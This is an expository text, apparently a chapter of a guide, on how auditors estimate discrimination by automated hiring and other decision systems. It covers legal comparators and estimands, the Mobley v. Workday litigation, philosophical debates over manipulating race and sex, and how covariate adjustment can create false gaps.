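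European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The European Court of Human Rights defines direct discrimination as different treatment of people in "analogous, or relevantly similar, situations" based on an identifiable characteristic (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*), and EU law has a similar definition. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intention behind it. The practice is lawful if it is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Direct discrimination cannot in principle be justified, so a court's classification matters a good deal when a screener never receives an applicant's sex but infers it from the text. Some scholars would treat that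 as direct discrimination.

In the EU, a complainant needs only enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination. The defendant must then rebut that presumption. An auditor working for the complainant can therefore leave open some explanations that the defendant's auditor will have to rule out.

### Two comparators for the same applicant

The person in a "relevantly similar" situation is the comparator, who may be real or hypothetical. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparator using a fictional researcher, Clara, who has published 12 papers. Her university, which considers only the number of publications, denied tenure to her and to Mike, who also has 12 papers, but granted it to Vincent, who has 18. Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's output more than men's. If she would have published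 about six more papers without having children, it is unclear whether Mike or Vincent was in her situation.

Mike is the *ceteris paribus* comparator and Vincent is the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, terms De Lara also used for the two analysts' counterfactuals. Clara's claim fails against Mike but succeeds against Vincent.

Formally, the *ceteris paribus* comparator for a complainant i is a person i′ with a different value of the protected attribute and

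d(x_i, x_i′) ≤ ε

where x is the list of unprotected attributes, d measures the distance between two lists, and ε is the largest distance the auditor will accept. For the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, the distance function also takes the protected attribute into account, so that a mother's 12 papers and a man's 18 can count as close. As with De Lara's counterfactuals, the two comparators coincide if the attribute does not influence anything in x. Once the auditor has chosen one, Alvarez and Ruggieri compare the two profiles' probabilities of success and not the two people's actual results, since one man's result could be luck.

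The invented company rejected a woman with four years' experience. In version 1, we assume that interrupted careers explain the women's shorter experience, and that she would have had six years as a man. In version 2, we assume that sex does not affect experience. The table shows the comparator's chance of being shortlisted minus hers.

| | All else equal | Experience adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Man with four years: 15% − 15% = 0 | Man with six years: 35% − 15% = 20 points |
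| Version 2 | Man with four years: 20% − 10% = 10 points | Man with four years: 20% − 10% = 10 points |

She has a case in version 2 whichever comparator the auditor uses. In version 1 she has one only if the auditor adjusts the comparator's experience and interrupted careers explain the gap. If the gap exists only because the men are older, the adjusted comparator also has four years' experience and the difference disappears.

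Alvarez and Ruggieri consider the *ceteris paribus* comparator useful for uncovering direct discrimination. They tie the *mutatis mutandis* comparator to substantive equality, the aim of correcting inherited disadvantage, which they regard as a goal of EU law more than of US law. They do not argue that either is better in general. The *mutatis mutandis* comparator has two weaknesses as evidence. Clara's six missing papers are estimated from other women's careers, and the university may reply that it did not decide who looked after her children. She might do better to claim indirect discrimination. That claim would depend on whether counting papers is a justified way to award tenure, and nobody would have to establish what she would have published as a man.

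### From the claim to the estimand

A complaint that "the system discriminates against women" could mean at least five things. The table gives the answer for each, in percentage points, for the two versions of the company, assuming that sex affects the shortlist only through experience and the name.

| What the complaint alleges | Estimand | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener marks down women's names | Effect of the name at this decision | 0 | −10 |
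| Being a woman, with all that follows from it, lowers an applicant's chances | Total effect of sex | −10 or 0, depending on why women have less experience | −10 |
| The screener rewards experience that women had less chance to gain | Effect of sex through experience | −10 or 0, for the same reason | 0 |
| The company shortlists fewer women | Plain difference in rates | −10 | −10 |
| The screener widened the gap | Effect of the screener on the gap | Unknown | Unknown |

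A claim of disparate treatment or direct discrimination requires an estimate of the effect of the attribute as the decision-maker perceived it, in this case through a name. The potential-outcomes framework suits this estimand because an auditor can change the name and leave the rest of the application alone. An auditor who reported the total effect instead would blame the screener for what families and earlier employers had done. If the complaint is about the experience requirement, however, reporting the effect of the name would clear the company in version 1 of direct discrimination, which the complaint did not allege.

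Analysts who use structural causal models usually estimate the total effect, which measures the full disadvantage in shortlisting. But neither of the US doctrines, disparate treatment and disparate impact, makes an employer liable for all of that disadvantage.

An auditor assessing indirect discrimination needs a graph to separate justified routes from unjustified ones. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, call a mediator an explaining variable if an employer can justify relying on it, and a proxy if not. In their hiring example, where the protected attribute is political belief, community service is an explaining variable because it shows suitability for the post, and home address is a proxy. The auditor then measures only the effect that passes through the proxies.

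The parties often dispute labels of this kind. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, partly because its scores drew on credit history, which tends to be worse among Black and Hispanic applicants. The plaintiffs argued that credit history was not a fair guide to whether tenants with housing vouchers would pay, because the voucher guarantees the landlord the monthly rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring.

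Binkyte and colleagues also propose that a single explaining variable makes a whole path acceptable, even if the path contains other mediators. That seems too generous. If an employer kept women out of its training scheme and then selected on skill, the path from sex through training to skill would count as acceptable because skill is an explaining variable.

Neither framework is needed for the plain difference in rates, which takes only counting. It can start a disparate impact case, but it cannot show which practice produced the gap. For that, let Z = 1 if the company uses the screener and Z = 0 if it does not, and let Y(z) be an applicant's result under each arrangement. The gap under arrangement z is

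G(z) = P(Y(z) = 1 | woman) − P(Y(z) = 1 | man)

and the screener's contribution is G(1) − G(0). Sex only sorts the applicants into groups here. The treatment is the screener, which a company can switch off, so the estimand satisfies even Holland's rule about what can be a cause. The company's files supply G(1), which is −10 points in both versions, but they contain nothing about G(0) because the screener read every application. Suppose the company now has recruiters judge a random sample without it, and they shortlist 28 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women. G(0) is then −4, and the screener accounts for six of the ten points.

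The same formula applies to less discriminatory alternatives if Z = 0 stands for a different screener, but the auditor must then also compare how well the two screeners predict good employees. Chien and colleagues point out that many models can be almost equally accurate and still produce different disparities, but that investigators have no efficient way to search for the ones with smaller disparities.

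### The evidence that investigators use

Chien and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching legal databases and the web up to May 2025, and they do not claim the list is complete. They report that courts typically rely on a test of statistical significance and the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below 80 per cent of another group's. The EEOC itself calls this a rule of thumb. Investigators often add regressions that control for legitimate business factors, and in algorithmic cases they may also submit profiles that are identical except for the protected attribute.

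After customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse terms, New York State's financial regulator investigated it in 2021, with regression as a central method. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination, and the bank traced each complainant's result to factors such as credit score, income and debt. A regression that controls for such factors compares women with financially similar men, as the *ceteris paribus* comparator does, so it leaves out any effect of sex on income or credit history.

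The data often don't record the protected attribute. Allstate, sued over its insurance prices, kept no record of its policyholders' race. In a settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to measure disparities by estimating race from surnames and addresses, which adds another source of error. Courts generally also want evidence that the practice caused the disparity, but Chien and colleagues found no validated causal method for measuring disparate impact that would withstand legal scrutiny. Several of the 15 cases settled, so it is hard to know whether courts would have accepted their statistics at trial.

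### Audit rules at the end of 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. Violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 each per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios, which divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Both versions of the invented company would have an impact ratio of 20/30, or 0.67, although only one of them penalizes women's names. The law sets no passing ratio, and its required categories are sex and race or ethnicity, so an employer can comply without comparing selection rates by age.

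*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes adding a test of each decision. The auditor replaces a candidate's protected attributes and their proxies with the advantaged group's values, keeps the "merit" features fixed, and reruns the scorer. In trials on census income data and criminal risk scores, correcting the decisions that changed reduced the disparity but did not bring it to legal parity, because the merit features were correlated with the protected attributes. The test needs no causal model of the applicants, but someone must still decide which features count as merit, the same judgement that Binkyte and colleagues require.

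The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and imposes transparency and human oversight duties on them. It also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not prescribe an estimand. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems, so auditors should confirm which date applies before citing the Act as a binding standard.

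A US executive order of 23 April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, and the EEOC deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. States have also added their own rules. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

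### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private suit concerns Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). An auditor in this case therefore has to measure how the software affects the gap between groups, rather than determine whether an employer would have hired Mobley if he had been white.

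In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on age, so other applicants over 40 could be notified and join. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). A June order let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools infer disability from proxies such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class on 14 September. She had not ruled by early December, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

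In its filings of 10 November, which Bot Mutiny describes in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes the causal element. It argues that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages. It also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

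Comparing employers with and without the feature is a sensible way to look for its effect, but these declarations are poor data for it. People who join such a suit have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. Rejection is also the usual result, since Workday's customers made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. A feature could push older applicants down the ranking without changing the overall rejection rate. It would be more useful to compare the age gap at employers that used the feature with the gap at those that did not, adjusting for differences between the two groups, but that requires applicants' ages.

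### Four questions to settle before requesting data

1. Who decided? Workday's skills tool rates applicants from "strong" to "low", and the company says that employers make the decisions. The tool could lower older applicants' ratings without changing a single rejection if recruiters ignored them. In certifying the collective, the court focused on whether applicants had to compete on unequal footing, which makes the rating itself an outcome worth measuring.

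2. At what moment? If the treatment is the name, the moment is when the screener opens the application. A recruiter's interview notes come later and may reflect the name, so the auditor should not adjust for them as for years of experience.

3. About whom? The auditor needs everyone who faced the decision, including those who succeeded. The collective that Mobley proposed consists of people aged 40 and over who were denied recommendations. That is a reasonable group to notify of a lawsuit, but nobody could calculate a selection rate from its files alone.

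4. Compared with what? The alternative may be the same application under another name, a man with adjusted experience, or the same applicants under a different screener.

The answers might turn the woman's complaint about the invented company's screener into this question: how many more of the women who applied for this job would the screener have shortlisted if the same applications had carried men's names?

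## Deciding what it means to change a person's race or sex

An auditor can test a woman's complaint of sex discrimination by putting a man's name on her application, but this changes only the name. Drawing a conclusion about sex or race requires saying what it would mean to change a person's sex or race, and statisticians, lawyers and philosophers have disagreed about that since the 1980s. Suppose an auditor sends a company the same résumé twice, once under the name Greg and once under the name Jamal. The résumé lists a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. The recruiter doesn't notice the repetition, shortlists Greg and rejects Jamal. The name made the difference, but whether the auditor may report that race did depends on what it means to change a person's race.

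### Holland's rule and Pearl's answer

In 1986 Holland published a motto that he and Rubin had coined, "no causation without manipulation". As the law professor Jim Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation*, under this motto even an analyst who works only from records must name an intervention that somebody could in principle carry out, though physical or ethical obstacles may prevent anyone from ever doing so.

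Holland's example was a student who does well in an exam. If her teacher coached her, the coaching is a possible cause, because the teacher could have withheld it. Holland thought that saying she did well because she is a woman could mean only that women did better than men. In his view, a unit whose attribute changed would be a different unit, so the student has no potential outcome as a man. By this rule the auditor can report an effect of the name Jamal but not an effect of race, which is awkward because Title VII prohibits discrimination based on race.

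Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the rule. In a structural causal model, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can change it. Sex counts as a cause because hormone levels and height depend on it. Pearl was answering two epidemiologists who had called the effect of obesity on mortality undefined because different ways of reaching the same body mass index can have different effects on survival. He replied that they had confused a state with the means of reaching it. Drivers sensibly talk about how tire pressure affects the ride, even though they can change the pressure only by changing the amount, volume or temperature of the gas. The operation do(X = x) likewise doesn't specify how X is changed. It sets X to x by the smallest sufficient change and leaves intact every process that responds to X.

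An auditor who uses Pearl's framework may draw a node for race, with arrows to name, schooling and address. The résumé experiment measures the effect along one of those paths. But the tire is a convenient example because physicists agree on what pressure is. Pearl concedes that body mass index is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which he would rather describe with a list of many factors. People disagree about which factors make up race and which are effects of it, and applying the do-operator does not resolve that disagreement.

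A change to someone's race can be well defined and still be the wrong one to consider. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a thought experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes so that the child will belong to another race. This change doesn't address a rejected applicant's question, because it would alter her whole life, and she might never have applied for the job. Weinberger also doubts that personal identity, which worried Holland, is the real difficulty, and argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could distinguish a rejection that race caused from one that race merely helped to predict.

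### The decider's perception as the treatment

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed defining the treatment as the race or sex that a particular decider, such as a recruiter or prosecutor, perceives a person to have. The treatment begins when that decider first perceives the trait. This satisfies Holland's rule because an experimenter can show a recruiter either name. In the résumé case, the auditor may report an effect of perceived race, provided that the name changed the recruiter's perception of race and nothing else that affected the decision.

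Recruiters don't always read a name as the auditor intended. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, therefore recommends measuring the "first stage", the difference in social identity that the decision-maker perceives. Suppose that 10 per cent of recruiters take Greg to be Black, 70 per cent take Jamal to be Black, and Jamal is shortlisted 3 percentage points less often than Greg. If the names differ in nothing else, being perceived as Black lowers the shortlisting rate by 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 percentage points.

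The greater benefit of Greiner and Rubin's proposal is that it specifies when the treatment occurs. Nearly everything in a personnel file comes after sex itself, as experience did in De Lara's example. But if the treatment is one recruiter's perception of an applicant's sex at a particular time, the applicant's degree and years of experience were already fixed, and the auditor may adjust for them. Greiner's blog post *Causation and Manipulation, V* adds that entire lawsuits sometimes depend on this distinction. It also lists questions that still can't be answered this way because there is no identifiable single decider, such as the effect of gender on salaries nationwide.

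Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, applied the proposal to automated decisions. They call a process fair if a specific intervention on the perceived attribute, at a particular time, has no effect on the decision. Their basic test requires the average effect to be zero, E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0. Because harm to some applicants and favors to others can cancel in an average, they also define a stricter test, which requires a zero effect within every group of applicants who share the same covariates, fixed before the intervention. In hiring, which covariates are fixed by then depends on the stage under study.

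| Perception under study | Fixed beforehand, so available for adjustment | Comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| By a college admissions office | School record | Degree, experience, rating, interview score |
| By the screener who opens the application | Degree, experience | Rating, interview score |
| By the interviewer | Degree, experience, screener's rating | Interview score |
| By the manager who makes the final choice | All of these, including the interview score | The hiring decision |

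Suppose that 100 men and 100 equally qualified women reach the interview. The interviewer rates 50 of the men and 30 of the women "good", and a manager who sees only the ratings and the names hires everyone rated good. An auditor who adjusts for the rating compares men and women with the same rating and finds no difference in hiring. This result is correct for the manager, but it misses the effect of the interviewer's perception of the applicants' sex, which lowered the share of women rated good by 20 percentage points. Rahmattalabi and Xiang warn against this error, known as post-treatment bias.

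They also point out that choosing a late moment makes ignorability easier to defend, because more of the recorded variables precede the treatment. But the estimate then leaves out any discrimination at earlier stages, since its effects are already in the covariates. An employer's expert therefore has a reason to argue for a late moment and a complainant's expert for an early one, so the auditor should choose the moment before anyone has seen the estimates.

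Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, take a different approach to finding something an experimenter can change. They treat race as an aggregate of elements, some of which are easier to alter than others. The name on a résumé is one of these elements, and the auditor reports what happened when the name changed. This modest approach is often wise, because it discourages anyone from presenting the effect of a name as the effect of race in general. Weinberger objects that it doesn't explain the design of the experiment. Replacing Greg with Gary also changes the name, but no auditor would make that swap, because it gives the recruiter no new information about race.

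### The objection that race is not a separate ingredient

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, grants that experimenters can get around the practical limits on manipulating race, but argues that they misunderstand what race is. On the constructivist view she defends, categories such as Black and white came out of slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation, and "race" refers to a position in that system, not to a skin color or a name. An experimenter who changes a sign of race and claims to have changed only race has reduced race to its signs. If changing the sign also changes what everything else about the person means, the two applicants being compared are no longer identical apart from race.

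Kohler-Hausmann's illustration, as Weinberger retells it, is a society in which Royals wear purple capes and commoners step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. An anthropologist who reports that capes make commoners step aside has found a true regularity but missed the social order behind it. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that nobody can detect discrimination from a causal contrast without also having an account of the category and a moral theory of fair treatment. This challenges both frameworks, because a potential-outcomes analyst who makes race the treatment and a structural analyst who sets the value of a race variable both assume that race can change while the rest of the person stays the same.

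A more technical version of the objection, which Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) call the modularity problem in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, applies only to structural models. A do-intervention requires that an analyst can set each variable separately from the others. Nobody can change an object from red to blue and leave it crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red, not an effect of it. If names such as Jamal are part of what makes up race in the United States, an arrow from race to name wrongly treats part of race as an effect of race. The same objection can be made to the arrow from sex to name in the invented company's graph.

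Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that Greiner and Rubin's treatment has the same problem, even though it concerns the recruiter's belief. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips, with or without a pointed hat and warts. People who see the hat and warts see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself, so it would be misleading to say that both audiences perceive the same gestures and differ only in whether they also perceive a witch.

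The same applies, they argue, to a prosecutor who reads an arrest file. The usual estimand, with D for perceived race (b or w) and X for everything else in the file, is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

This notation suggests that X means the same thing in both terms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace X with a combined variable DX, whose values bx and wx stand for the record of a person whom the prosecutor sees as Black or as white:

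E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)]

The missing comma is deliberate and marks a single bundled treatment. Suppose both files give the place of arrest as Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the Black man's presence there unremarkable and the white man's surprising, so matching the files on location can introduce a new difference between the two men.

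There is good evidence that people perceive race together with other characteristics, such as behaviour and social status. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments in which observers more readily described a shove as violent when it came from a Black person, and more often classified people in high-status clothing as white. In *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, St'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeisser (2026) studied 330,000 Brazilian workers, using employers' records of their race, the workers' own declarations and skin tone measured from photographs. Employers' classifications differed from workers' own in more than 20 per cent of cases, and different employers sometimes classified the same worker differently. Among people with the same skin tone, university graduates were 10 percentage points more likely to be classified as white.

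These results are compatible with the perception approach. If a degree affects both how an employer classifies a worker and whether the employer hires them, it is a confounder, and an auditor can adjust for it. But the results do show that self-declared race is a poor measure of the treatment Greiner and Rubin have in mind.

The new notation also doesn't change what an auditor would do. With either formula, she sends the same two files and computes the same difference. Both potential outcomes and structural equations allow the effect of a record to vary with perceived race. The step that changes is the judgment of whether the difference is discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann examine an example from *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020). Prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their alleged offenses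 and arrest records were similar, which Gaebler and colleagues took as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect. But suppose a prosecutor knows that the police arrest Black people more readily, and reasonably treats a prior arrest as weaker evidence against a Black man than against a white man. He might then charge Black arrestees less often than white arrestees with the same record. Whether that would be discrimination depends on whether equal records call for equal treatment, which no estimate can establish.

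The résumé case raises the same problem. Names that readers associate with Black people also lead them to assume the applicant is from a lower social class. If the auditor picks names that suggest the same class, she removes those assumptions from the measured effect. Otherwise, she counts them as part of how readers perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask her to state which choice she made and defend it, which a competent audit report can do.

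### Two ways to keep race as a cause

Weinberger defends the name experiment by describing it differently. An ordinary intervention on a signal, such as a name, cuts it off from its causes, and a name cut off from race would carry no information about race. In what Weinberger calls a signal manipulation, the experimenter gives the signal the value it would have had if the category it signals had been different. The experimenter therefore replaces Jamal with Greg rather than with a random string of letters. The auditor can then report that race influenced the shortlisting through the name, without knowing how many people read the résumé or when each of them formed a belief.

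Constructivists suspect that separating race from its signals treats race as a fact of nature. Weinberger responds with an example from the art market. A genuine painting is worth more than a perfect copy only by convention, so the value of authenticity is a social construct. A dealer could test how authenticity affects price by listing a genuine work as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer, and nobody would infer from this that authenticity is just the label. Similarly, having a commoner wear a Royal's cape and carry a Royal's stick is a fair test of whether commoners are treated worse on the sidewalk, even if it can't explain why the society has Royals.

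The analogy works as long as the list of signals is short. In 2017 some academics staged the first Clinton–Trump debate with the sexes reversed and the words and gestures copied exactly. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people judge a smiling man and a smiling woman differently, so this does not show that Clinton's sex did her no harm. A better test might change the smile too, then perhaps the voice and the posture, and it is hard to say where to stop. Weinberger accepts that in such cases the causal question may no longer have a clear meaning.

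The Howard degree stays on the résumé when the name changes, so the recruiter may take Greg to be Black as well. An auditor who found no effect of the name could then conclude little about the effect of race. On Weinberger's account, a white applicant whom an employer rejects after mistaking him for Black has not suffered racial discrimination, because the signal was false. Weinberger admits that this is controversial, and many lawyers would resist it. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the applicant did receive the treatment, since the employer perceived him as Black.

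Mossé and colleagues think that Weinberger avoids the modularity problem by giving up the view that created it. To keep race separate from everything an experimenter might vary, he has to call names, universities and neighborhoods mere signals, which leaves race with little more than appearance and ancestry. They propose using two models instead of one. For example, if a bird has learned to peck at anything red, a detailed model might attribute a peck to the object being crimson, while a simpler model attributes it to the object being red. A rule they call an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if it meets a condition they call causal consistency, which means that changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model has the same effect on pecking as changing red to blue in the simpler one.

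Race becomes the simple variable, and appearance, name, schooling and the rest are the detailed ones. Each model has to be modular only within itself, so it does no harm that nobody can change race without changing some of its parts. The résumé experiment then measures an effect of race if

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

The equation holds, even approximately, only if different ways of changing an applicant's race have nearly the same effect. Suppose that changing Greg to Jamal lowers the callback rate by 3 points, while changing Harvard to Howard lowers it by 9. Then race has no single effect for the experiment to estimate, and the auditor should report the two effects separately. She can't detect this difference with an experiment that varies only the name. The abstraction account answers the claim that race cannot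 appear in a causal model, but it assumes that these effects are nearly equal, which the auditor has to check empirically.

She also needs to defend the comparison itself. Few real people may match the résumé with Jamal's name on it, and Mossé and colleagues say that such an unusual pair is informative only if the two applicants deserve similar treatment. The same issue divided the Supreme Court in *Bostock*, where an employer had dismissed a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would also have dismissed. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but only the majority's also changes his orientation, and the judges had to choose between them on legal and moral grounds.

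### What perception means for a program

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use "perception" to mean forming a belief about race, not just registering a cue. That definition fits a recruiter, but for software "perception" can refer to several things, some of which an auditor can control much more than others.

| What "perception" refers to | Can an auditor set it? | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| A field for sex or race | Yes, by editing the field and rerunning the program | Other inputs, if the program calculates them from the field |
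| A name | Yes | Apparent age, class and ethnicity |
| A proxy such as a postcode | Yes | Commuting distance and anything else tied to the area |
| An inference inside the model | Not directly from outside | Hard to know |

A field recording the applicant's sex comes closest to what the formulas assume, a variable that can be set directly, but many screening programs have no such field. Removing the field does not stop a program from responding to sex, since the applicant's name and career history may still indicate it. If a program ignores the field, changing it will have no effect even if the program penalizes women's names, so an auditor who tests only the field can clear a system that discriminates.

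Names and postcodes are different treatments, even when both signal the same group. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that a résumé experiment that varied the postcode would have produced a different result from one that varied the name. A postcode may also affect the decision for reasons unrelated to race, such as an employer's preference for staff who live nearby. An auditor who changes the postcode should find out whether the program uses it to calculate travel time and, if so, either hold travel time fixed or report that it changed.

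Software makes one of the earlier difficulties easier to handle. A recruiter would notice eight versions of the same application, but a program that keeps no memory processes each one separately. The auditor can therefore test all eight combinations of two names, two universities and two postcodes to see whether the cues have similar effects and whether one cue makes another matter more. This directly checks causal consistency for the cues she chose and shows whether the Howard degree had been hiding the effect of the name.

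An inference inside the model is harder to manipulate, because an auditor who edits the text controls the cue and observes the decision but doesn't control what the model computes in between. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, one claim concerns medical leave as a sign of disability. Adding a period of leave to an otherwise identical application would show how the leave affects the score. It would not show that the software had inferred a disability, because the program might penalize any gap in employment. A second test, with a gap of the same length for travel, would help to separate the two explanations. Someone with access to the model's internal values could look for a pattern that tracks disability and alter it while the program runs, but would first have to show that the pattern does not also track age or time out of work.

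The auditor also needs to be careful about when the treatment occurs. Most language models process text from left to right, so a name at the top of an application can affect how the model processes every line below it. The model may give the same ten years of experience different weight for Greg than for Jamal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar point about prosecutors. Here the auditor can allow the reweighting, because it is part of the effect of the name. She should hold the rest of the application's text fixed and let everything the program derives from it change. If a vendor's first model turns each application into a skills rating and a second model ranks the applicants by rating, she should not adjust for the rating, because it comes after the treatment, as the interview score did.

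## Estimating discrimination from records of past decisions

An auditor often has only records, such as applications and shortlists, or arrests and charges. Nobody assigned the names or races in them at random, so she has to adjust for other differences between the groups. The adjustment formula is easy to apply once she has chosen the covariates, but choosing them is harder. A bad choice can produce an estimated gap between the groups even when the system treats everyone alike.

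### Two ways to choose the covariates

An auditor who follows Rubin starts by imagining an experiment that assigns names to applications at random. She then asks how the women's applications differed from the men's when the screener opened them, and collects covariates until she can argue that names are as good as randomly assigned among applications with the same covariate values. Rubin (2008) advises doing all this without looking at outcomes. This is useful in a lawsuit, where an expert who has already seen the gap in outcomes could pick the covariates that suit the client. Rubin adds that an analyst will often have to reject a data set because it lacks key covariates or overlap.

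With many covariates, few applications share an exact profile. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that adjusting for a single number, the propensity score, is enough to remove bias due to all the observed covariates. The propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment given those covariates, in this case the probability that an application with a certain profile carries a woman's name. The proof doesn't cover unrecorded covariates.

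An auditor who follows Pearl draws the causal graph, lists the back-door paths from the name to the shortlist, and looks for a set of covariates that blocks them all. In *What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference*, Pearl (2020) calls the choice of covariates "intractable in the language of conditional ignorability". By contrast, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2019 blog post about exercise and lung cancer that if one first imagines an experiment that assigns people to levels of exercise, there are no back-door paths to worry about, only differences between the groups that one would like to adjust for.

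Imbens notes that *The Book of Why* leaves drawing the causal graph to specialists in the subject. For a hiring system, those specialists are the vendor's engineers and the employer's recruiters, who may be on one side of the dispute.

For the invented company's screener, an auditor using either method would adjust for experience. The two methods can lead to different adjustments when a covariate differs between the groups but is not a common cause of the name and the result.

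### How adjusting for experience can create a gap

Suppose some people get a referral from a professional network at the start of their careers. The referral (R) helps them gain experience, and the screener also rewards it directly. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each gender have a referral, so gender (G) and referral are independent. The chance of having high experience is 0.1 for a woman without a referral, 0.5 for a woman with one, 0.5 for a man without one and 0.9 for a man with one. The screener shortlists 30 per cent of applicants without a referral and 60 per cent of those with one, whatever their gender or experience. Everyone's name reveals their gender.

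With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Applicants compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0 |
| High experience | 165 of 300 (55.0%) | 345 of 700 (49.3%) | −5.7 points |
| Low experience | 285 of 700 (40.7%) | 105 of 300 (35.0%) | −5.7 points |
| With a referral, at either level of experience | 60% | 60% | 0 |
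| Without a referral, at either level of experience | 30% | 30% | 0 |

An auditor who adjusts only for experience finds men 5.7 points worse off in both groups, and a larger sample would make her more confident in this wrong result. If she adjusts for both experience and referral, or for neither, she finds no difference, which is correct because the screener ignores gender.

The false gap arises because a woman rarely gains high experience without a referral. Of the 300 highly experienced women, 250 (83 per cent) had a referral, compared with 450 of the 700 highly experienced men (64 per cent). Comparing men and women with equal experience therefore compares women with men who were less likely to have had referrals. The same is true at low experience, where 36 per cent of the women and 17 per cent of the men had referrals.

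In terms of potential outcomes, ignorability given experience fails because the auditor has omitted referral. Among equally experienced applicants, more of the women had referrals, so they would have been shortlisted more often than the men under either name. In the graph, experience is a collider on the path G → experience ← R → shortlist. Adjusting for experience opens this path, and also adjusting for referral closes it again.

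Both diagnoses are correct, but they suggest different remedies if the company never recorded referrals. An auditor who thinks she has omitted a variable will look for the missing data and may give up if she can't find it. One who has drawn the graph can see that she should leave experience out. Adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment would not have excluded experience, since the applicants gained it before the screener saw their names. Nor would adjusting only for variables that visibly differ between the groups, since 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have high experience. That rule would also have dropped referrals, which are equally common in both groups, even though adjusting for them helps.

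Leaving experience out works only because this screener ignores it. If high experience added ten points to an applicant's chance of being shortlisted, the plain comparison would put men four points ahead, because more of them have high experience. Adjusting for experience alone would still put them 5.7 points behind, and only adjusting for both experience and referral would give the correct effect of the name, which is zero. Most real screeners reward experience, so an auditor usually needs the referral data as well.

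### The dispute of 2007–2009

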